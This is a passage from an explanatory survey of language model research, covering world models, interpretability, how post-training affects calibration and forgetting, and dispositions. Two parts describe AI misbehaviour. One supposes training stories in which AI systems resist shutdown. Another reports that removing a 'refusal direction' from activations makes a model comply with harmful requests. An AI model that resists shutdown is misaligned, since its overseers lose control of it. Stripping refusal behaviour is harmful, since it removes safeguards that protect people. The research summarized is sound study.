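Training might leave such errors in place because replacing a collection of local rules with one consistent map would lower the loss only slightly and could require a large change to the network's computation. Tracking a position through a long list of turns also takes many steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making networks deeper substantially improved their results on the taxi task, while making them wider had almost no effect. Some of the incoherence may therefore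 be due to the architecture.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without representing what physicists consider the underlying law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also applies to falling apples and tides.

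Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already represented Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily. The predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to describe them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions learned the correct law.

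The comparison is a stricter test of the transformer than it looks. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Two planets with different masses can therefore have the same past and future positions, so even a perfect predictor would have little need to distinguish them. At best, we could expect it to represent the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. This objection doesn't explain why the formulas also had the wrong dependence on distance.

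*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighboring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its word vectors with an R² of 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances and forces.

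Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler had, while one given only the most recent positions represented the force. Both were trained to predict the next position, so the difference came from how much of the past each could use.

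Vafa and colleagues ran a similar fine-tuning test on networks trained to play Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The transformer did so 70 percent of the time, and an untrained one did so 71 percent of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, the board it produced often had wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered what they call "enough of" the board for its original task.

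This fine-tuning result is consistent with the successful board probes. The probes show that the board can be read from the original network and that the network uses it to make predictions, but the network does not necessarily rely on the board when it learns something new.

### Why capable agents need a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about systems that pursue goals. The result applies when the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

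Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 percent of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches when k is close to 30, so we can estimate the probability from its choices.

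For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when P is 50 percent. When P is 0.1 percent, the bound is about 0.5 points, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore be capable in this sense without having learned about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its next action achieves, it may be impossible to infer anything about these probabilities from its choices.

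Low prediction loss is a much weaker condition than the theorem's. It only requires good predictions on average over the training data, while the theorem requires the agent to do well on every goal up to a certain length, including goals that take it to unfamiliar places. For example, the taxi networks found valid routes on at least 96 percent of ordinary trips, but the two trained on shortest routes nearly always failed when 10 percent of their turns were random, so those two would not satisfy the theorem's condition.

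The theorem shows only that the agent's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. The agent's activations may not represent those probabilities in a readable form, and the agent may not plan with them.

Later work relaxes the conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows which individual transitions an agent must have learned if it is good at only some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state. It also shows that the conclusion fails if every state looks the same to the agent. The best behavior then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from what the agent does.

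### How orderly the representations are

If the world largely determines how networks represent it, different networks should end up with similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is already happening, an idea they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. They found that as models improve, those trained on images and those trained on text become more alike in which things they represent as similar. They suggest that all these networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

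An experiment with Othello provides some small-scale support. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But all seven were transformers trained on the same game, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether more varied systems would also learn similar features.

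Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued for a less optimistic view in 2025. They compared networks that produce the same picture. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly selected images they liked, and others had learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could make a meaningful change, such as opening a skull's mouth. Similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the whole picture, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to "fractured" and "entangled" representations. The networks were tiny and each produced only one picture, so the result may not apply to language models, but it does show that two networks with nearly identical outputs can be organized very differently inside.

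In late 2026, several studies suggested that language models are more orderly than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for the common view that individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

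*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

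A model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss within 2.9 percent of its normal value. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Clear neurons also wouldn't make a world model consistent, since a network trained on taxi rides could have one neuron for each street and still include streets that don't exist.

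Cammarata's results for InceptionV1, an older image classifier, suggest that the loss isn't the main source of this order. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. After changes to the architecture meant to help deep networks learn, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the training data and model size were the same.

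## What fine-tuning does to calibration

The arguments for calibration in base models all depend on a proper loss. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward, which usually depends on the answer the model gives and not on how much probability it assigned to that answer.

### What a reward pays for

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model can narrow the possibilities down to two answers. The first is right 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, and nothing in the question shows which case applies. A base model minimizes its cross-entropy by giving the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Now suppose the model earns one point for each correct answer it samples. If it gives the first answer with probability v, its expected reward is

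0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v.

This is a straight line, like the absolute error in the rain example, so the best value of v is 1. A model that keeps its calibrated probabilities earns 0.58 points per question, and one that always gives the first answer earns 0.70. Becoming overconfident is a simple change that raises the reward, so the simple-change test now works against calibration.

RLHF limits this effect by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀ be the starting model, which we take to be the base model, and let r(y) be the expected reward for answer y. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

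Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To solve this, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So the best model's probabilities are the base probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

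In the example, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by e⁴, or about 55, from 7:3 to 127:1. The model now gives the first answer a probability of 99.2 percent, but it is still right 70 percent of the time. The expected reward is 0.697, close to the maximum of 0.7, while the cross-entropy on these questions rises from 0.61 to 1.46 nats.

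A stronger penalty preserves calibration but gives up most of the reward. With β = 1, the model's confidence is 78 percent and its expected reward is only 0.61. With β = 10, its confidence is 71 percent and its expected reward stays close to 0.58.

This calculation describes the optimum. Real training stops before reaching it but can still move far toward it. In one RLVR run, mean confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98.

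DPO makes models overconfident in a slightly different way. Its loss is a cross-entropy for predicting which of two responses people prefer. If training has multiplied the model's odds of giving the first response rather than the second by R, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is Rᵝ/(1 + Rᵝ). Suppose people prefer the first response in 70 percent of comparisons and β is 0.1. To predict this correctly, the model must multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If it started with 70 percent confidence in the first response, it ends with 99.99 percent. The model's answers are then badly calibrated even though its implied predictions about preferences are perfectly calibrated.

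### Models before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of this effect. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. OpenAI calculated these figures over all four answer options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than measuring only the chosen answer would. For example, suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 99.2 and 0.8 percent when the correct figures are 70 and 30, and rightly rules out the other two. Its error would be 0.15 over all four options but 0.29 for the chosen answer. The before-and-after comparison is still fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other post-training stages.

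Open models show a similar change. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six newer base models with their post-trained versions. Base models don't normally use a chat template, which marks the user's words and the assistant's. To check whether this format caused any difference in calibration, the researchers tested each post-trained model both with the template and with the same plain prompt as the base model. The average ECE over all four options on MMLU was as follows.

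| Kind of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Most of the damage to calibration appeared even without the template, so post-training had changed the model itself. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with the plain prompt and another 1.1 with the template. The damage varied a lot between models. The calibration error in the answer letters rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3.

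These comparisons cover whole pipelines, and reinforcement learning isn't always the stage that worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) applied three epochs of RLHF to a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset, and the model's ECE did not get significantly worse. But in the comparison of three related Mistral models, the version with supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

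Calibration also depends on which behavior the reward encourages. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage calibration by training Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. The model gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and lost one for contradicting it. It could also earn up to half a point for using confident language.

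Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo calls the starting model a base model, but before training it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, which he attributes to instruction tuning. Much of the usual damage to calibration had therefore probably occurred before the experiment began. The formula for the optimum suggests another reason for the small effect. Reward changes the odds between two answers only if they receive different rewards, and the MMLU questions contained no planted answer to agree with, so any harm had to spread from the training prompts to a different kind of question.

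### Why studies of supervised fine-tuning disagree

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident on MMLU than their base models, whichever instruction dataset they were trained on. Yet supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, so the theory seems to predict that it should leave a model calibrated.

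Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it in three ways on the same questions. These are the averages over seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
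| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie, Liu and Yao's experiments, GRPO and DPO both lowered expected calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Their abstract says both methods degraded confidence reliability, but the results support only the narrower claim that supervised fine-tuning improved confidence far more than GRPO or DPO did. The results also can't show how much GRPO or DPO would harm a calibrated model, because the starting model was already overconfident.

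The two studies differ in almost everything that the theory says should matter.

| | Huang and colleagues | Xie, Liu and Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base models | A model already trained with reinforcement learning |
| Training data | General instructions with good responses | Training questions from the same benchmarks used for testing, with judgments of whether answers were correct |
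| Confidence measured | Probability of a multiple-choice answer | Probability of a label, or of "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct |
| Test questions | A different kind from the training data | The same kind as the training data |

A proper loss favors calibration on the data it averages over. Xie, Liu and Yao trained their model on correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and trivia questions, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. They then used the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence on new questions from the same benchmarks. Cross-entropy therefore trained the same quantity they measured, on the same distribution, so the classical theory of calibration applies almost directly.

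Minimizing loss on instruction data doesn't guarantee calibration on MMLU. Suppose answers for which a model has a certain amount of evidence are right 95 percent of the time in the instruction data but only 70 percent of the time on MMLU. Cross-entropy on the instruction data favors 95 percent confidence in these answers, which is 25 points too high for MMLU. Telling the two situations apart lowers the loss in pretraining, which covers a huge variety of text, but it does much less to lower the loss on a narrower fine-tuning dataset.

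Huang and colleagues also blame the shift in distribution. They cite a theorem that puts an upper bound on the calibration error on new kinds of data, and the bound gets looser as a network's internal features become more alike. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning makes features more alike. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning could increase the error, but a looser upper bound doesn't prove that it does.

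In their measurements, calibration depended on the choice of fine-tuning data. LLaMA3-8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Alpaca, compared with 0.050 for Tulu3 and 0.038 for OpenHermes. Label smoothing lowered the Tulu3 figure to 0.012. In Sahoo's control experiment, one pass through 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers left the ECE on MMLU almost unchanged, at 0.099 compared with 0.097.

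These findings are compatible because supervised fine-tuning can calibrate a model on questions like those in its training data and make it overconfident on others. To test this directly, researchers could start from one base model, apply each method to the same data, and measure calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

### What a temperature change can repair

If post-training makes a model systematically overconfident, a simple method called temperature scaling may correct it. This method divides the logits by a temperature T, so a higher T moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Kadavath and colleagues tried it on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause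 distortions that temperature scaling can't correct.

The formula for the optimum helps to explain why a single number could work. Suppose again that each question has two plausible answers, that the base model is calibrated, and that the reward is one point for a correct answer. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning makes the model much too confident on every question, but dividing its log-odds by 5.7 comes close to restoring the original probabilities:

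| Base probability of the likelier answer | After reward training | After temperature repair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 60% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |

It works because answers with higher probability under the base model also earn more reward. For probabilities not too far from 50 percent, the difference in reward is about half the base model's log-odds, so reward training multiplies the log-odds by roughly 1 + 1/(2β), which is 6 in this case. Dividing the new log-odds by a similar number reverses the change.

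Raising the temperature fails to restore calibration when the reward depends on something other than correctness. Suppose the base model correctly assigns two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, but human raters prefer the second answer's tone and give it 0.1 points more. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, fine-tuning raises the second answer's probability to 64 percent. Raising the temperature can lower it toward 50 percent but not to the correct 40 percent, because temperature doesn't change which answer is more probable.

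More flexible corrections do better. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small addition to the model that chooses a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10 to 50 percent or more over earlier correction methods, which suggests that RLHF distorts some predictions more than others. Sahoo used 200 labeled questions to fit a correction that can also adjust the four answer letters relative to one another. On the other 800 questions, it lowered the ECE of the sycophancy-trained model from 0.107 to 0.042. The same correction lowered the starting model's ECE less, from 0.101 to 0.060, so there is no sign that sycophancy training made the errors harder to repair.

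### Whether the information is hidden or lost

At the theoretical optimum, post-training preserves all the information in the base model's distribution, because anyone who knows the rewards and β can recover that distribution by dividing each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling. In practice, nobody knows the effective reward for every answer, and training doesn't follow the formula exactly.

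Xie, Liu and Yao sorted Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, yet accuracy across those nine rose steadily from 65 percent to nearly 100 percent. Although the model looked certain of nearly everything, its probabilities still distinguished safe answers from doubtful ones, through differences too small to show at three decimal places.

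This causes trouble for anyone who uses the probabilities without correcting them. In one experiment, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent, because few answers had confidence between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2 to 84 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model got 95 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy by looking up documents for 58 percent of the questions.

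Some information does seem to disappear from the output. After DPO, the eight most confident groups on BoolQ all had accuracies between 92 and 96 percent, and accuracy rose little with confidence. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because it rescales confidence without changing the order. For the same reason, temperature can't explain the benefit of supervised fine-tuning, which raised AUROC as well as lowering ECE. The extra information may already have been in the network, or the model may have learned it from thousands of labeled judgments.

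*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO was significantly overconfident, and that calibration-aware fine-tuning reduced the overconfidence. As models are fine-tuned further for performance, however, they enter what the paper calls a "non-calibratable" regime. In that regime, its method adds a penalty on expected calibration error (ECE) to the loss to keep that error low.

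In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much of a base model's confidence survives supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained small models on nine data mixtures, fine-tuned them all on the same instructions, and checked whether the mixtures that produced the most confident base models also produced the most confident fine-tuned ones. The average correlation across benchmarks was 0.66 for models with 240 million parameters but 0.41 for those with a billion, although accuracy carried over better in the larger models. With only two sizes and nine mixtures, this is weak evidence that confidence carries over less as models grow. The result also concerns average confidence, which can persist whether or not it is accurate.

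Another approach is to use the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the base version was well calibrated on MMLU and that the post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a similar method from 2025 that needs no labeled answers.

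Such methods can't just copy the base model's confidence. When the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence is for an answer the post-trained model didn't give. The post-trained model may also be right more often. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63 percent on MMLU before post-training and 69 percent after it, so confidence that matched the base model's accuracy would be about 6 points too low on average. A successful correction gives developers a good reason to keep the base model, but it doesn't show that the post-trained model kept the information, because the information comes from the base model.

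### Confidence in words

Most users never see a model's probabilities, only whether it hedges. Adjusting the temperature to improve calibration does little to change how much a model hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at maximum temperature, models were more likely to use phrases that express certainty than phrases that express doubt.

Reward models may be part of the cause. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favored high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, one open reward model gave average scores of 4.0 to plain answers, 0.8 to answers that expressed certainty and −1.9 to answers that expressed doubt. By the formula for the optimum with β = 1, a gap of 5.9 points would multiply the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360. Such a shift matters because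 people relied on plain answers 86 percent of the time, nearly as often as on answers that expressed certainty, but on hedged answers only 10 percent of the time.

Post-trained models also have more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of a conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Across the six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, by 16 points measured by P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, with more confidence in the user's answer.

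If an assistant is usually right, the fact that it gave an answer is evidence for that answer, and this inference could explain some of the gap. The inference fails in the multiple-choice test because the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's part, including ones the model would never have chosen. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". But the gap also appeared on school mathematics and on questions without listed options, so forced choices probably don't explain all of it. A simple remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.18 for stated percentages.

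### Calibration of deployed models

Studies of commercial models mostly rely on the models' stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities. With temperature scaling, its ECE was often less than half as large. In the later study, the open models' probabilities were better calibrated than their stated confidence, but the researchers asked about each option separately and did not apply temperature scaling.

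*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence in their answers and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam but underconfident on easier questions about science and reading.

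Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. To vary the difficulty without changing the task, they also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables provided the correct probabilities. On average, the models gave a 34 percent chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10 percent, and an 81 percent chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92 percent.

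People make the same kind of error, which can occur without any general tendency toward overconfidence. If stated confidence changes only a little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The overall 9-point gap therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

Models built to reason step by step did much better on the lifespan task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Such models typically go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always ruin stated confidence. But a model can work out the chance of dying within a certain age range from population statistics, without knowing how reliable its own memory or reasoning is.

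These models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. Outside researchers can ask such models to state their confidence, but to repeat the comparison OpenAI published for GPT-4, they need the developer to give them access to both the base model and the output probabilities.

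## What fine-tuning does to knowledge, truth features and dispositions

Post-training damages calibration because a reward for correct answers also favors overconfidence. By contrast, forgetting a fact such as the capital of France rarely increases the reward. But the reward doesn't prevent forgetting either, so a model may lose knowledge as a side effect of learning something else.

### What base models and post-trained models share

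*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of base models with those of their post-trained versions. The main models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, each studied as a base model, with supervised fine-tuning only, and after full post-training.

To locate facts inside a model, researchers asked it to judge pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the activations for the true statement, then ran the model on the false one, substituting one recorded activation at a time. If a substitution pushed the answer toward "TRUE", the activation at that layer and word carried knowledge of the fact. Maps of these effects by layer and word had a correlation of at least 0.98 between the base and fully post-trained Llama on all seven sets of statements.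 Some of this agreement is automatic, because the two statements in a pair are identical up to the city's name, and substitutions before that point can't change the answer in any model.

In a more demanding test, Du and colleagues moved activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but transfers in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones.

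Post-training also preserved truth directions. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base Llama classified the fully post-trained model's activations with an average accuracy of 93.2 percent, compared with 92.7 percent for a probe built from the post-trained model. The base model's direction also worked just as well as the post-trained model's own for changing the post-trained model's verdicts, with average effects of 0.78 and 0.76 respectively on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

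Refusal was different. Researchers can find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, remove it from the activations to make a model comply, or add it to make the model refuse. Du and colleagues tried directions from all three versions of Llama on the fully post-trained one:

| Source of the refusal direction | Refusals of harmful requests, direction removed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
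|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Fully post-trained model | 1% | 100% |

The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so most of the refusal behavior must have come from post-training. The base model's refusal direction partly transferred to the version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers added the direction to that version, it refused 85 percent of harmless requests.

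Du and colleagues also looked for what makes post-trained models more confident. Some neurons in the last layer act like a temperature setting, changing how confident the model is without changing which token it ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had largely the same such neurons, with similar strengths, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

The statements in these tests are simple and undisputed, and ordinary post-training puts little pressure on a model to change how it represents them. Training that works against a truth feature could change these representations. Cooney's lie detectors, for example, were much less accurate on the activations of models trained to have hidden beliefs.

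### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured what models lose when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. For GRPO, they rewarded only correct answers and used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of programming problems. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved.

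With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model lost much more of its old ability for the same improvement. A robot-control model learning to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network that they trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes, whichever method they used. For the language models, it explained 71 percent.

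In principle, then, a model can forget as little under supervised fine-tuning as under reinforcement learning if the training examples are close to what it already does. The researchers confirmed this with the small network. When they fine-tuned it on the correct labels closest to its existing behavior, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own answers. Let p be the starting model's distribution over answers to a question, and let C be the set of correct answers. Suppose we want a distribution q that gives only correct answers. If p_C is the distribution p restricted to C and rescaled to sum to 1, then

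KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_C) − ln p(C).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest choice is q = p_C. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers gives the same distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest distribution that always earns the reward.

For example, suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" 42 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 28 percent and "Rome" 30 percent. The closest fully correct distribution gives "Paris" 60 percent and "It's Paris" 40 percent, and its divergence from the original is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats. If supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to always answer with one fixed sentence that it would have produced once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

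The theorem is about minimizing the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the starting one, but in the measurements, the divergence in the other direction best predicted forgetting. In the small network, the theorem's divergence predicted it almost as well, explaining 93 percent of the variation.

A concurrent study had proposed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also learns from wrong answers, making them less likely. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as the reinforcement learning method GRPO. A method that used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore made the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence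 on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Keeping knowledge while losing calibration

In the earlier example of a reward for correct answers, a model that gave two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent maximized its reward by always giving the first. That change also has a divergence of only 0.36 nats. Fine-tuning can therefore keep the model close to the original and preserve all its knowledge about the question, while making it assign 100 percent probability to answers that are right 70 percent of the time.

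Training a model on its own correct answers can make it overconfident, even though each round minimizes cross-entropy. Suppose a model answers many questions, each with two possible answers, and we keep only the correct responses. The first answer is right on 70 percent of the questions, and the model gives it 70 percent of the time. Correct first answers then make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of all responses, and correct second answers make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. The first answer makes up 84 percent of the responses we keep, so fitting them raises the model's confidence in it to 84 percent. A second round raises it to 93 percent. The loss is proper, but it calibrates the model to the filtered responses, which contain too few cases where the second answer was right.

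Accuracy benchmarks can't detect this damage, because a model gets the same score whether it gives its preferred answer a probability of 70 or 100 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their language model had already gone through post-training, so their results are compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. Together, the studies also show that no method is best at preserving everything. Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration on familiar questions far more than GRPO did in the experiments by Xie, Liu and Yao, but it caused more forgetting in those by Shenfeld and colleagues.

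### Why dispositions do not come free

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating with others or accepting correction. Base models have dispositions in the sense that they predict how a character will act, and developers can prompt them to predict the actions of an AI assistant.

Minimizing cross-entropy trains a model to match its data, whether the dispositions in that data are good or bad. Suppose a corpus contains many stories in which people try to shut down an AI system, and the system resists in 40 percent of them. A perfect predictor makes the system resist 40 percent of the time. A model that lowered this to 10 percent would increase its loss by 0.31 nats per story. If the system resisted in only 10 percent of the stories, the more cooperative model would have the lower loss. Models therefore learn cooperation, like courtesy, from their data, and it does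 not come free from minimizing the loss.

Some researchers worry that training on stories and articles about dangerous AI could make models behave dangerously, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also discusses this idea.

### Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI

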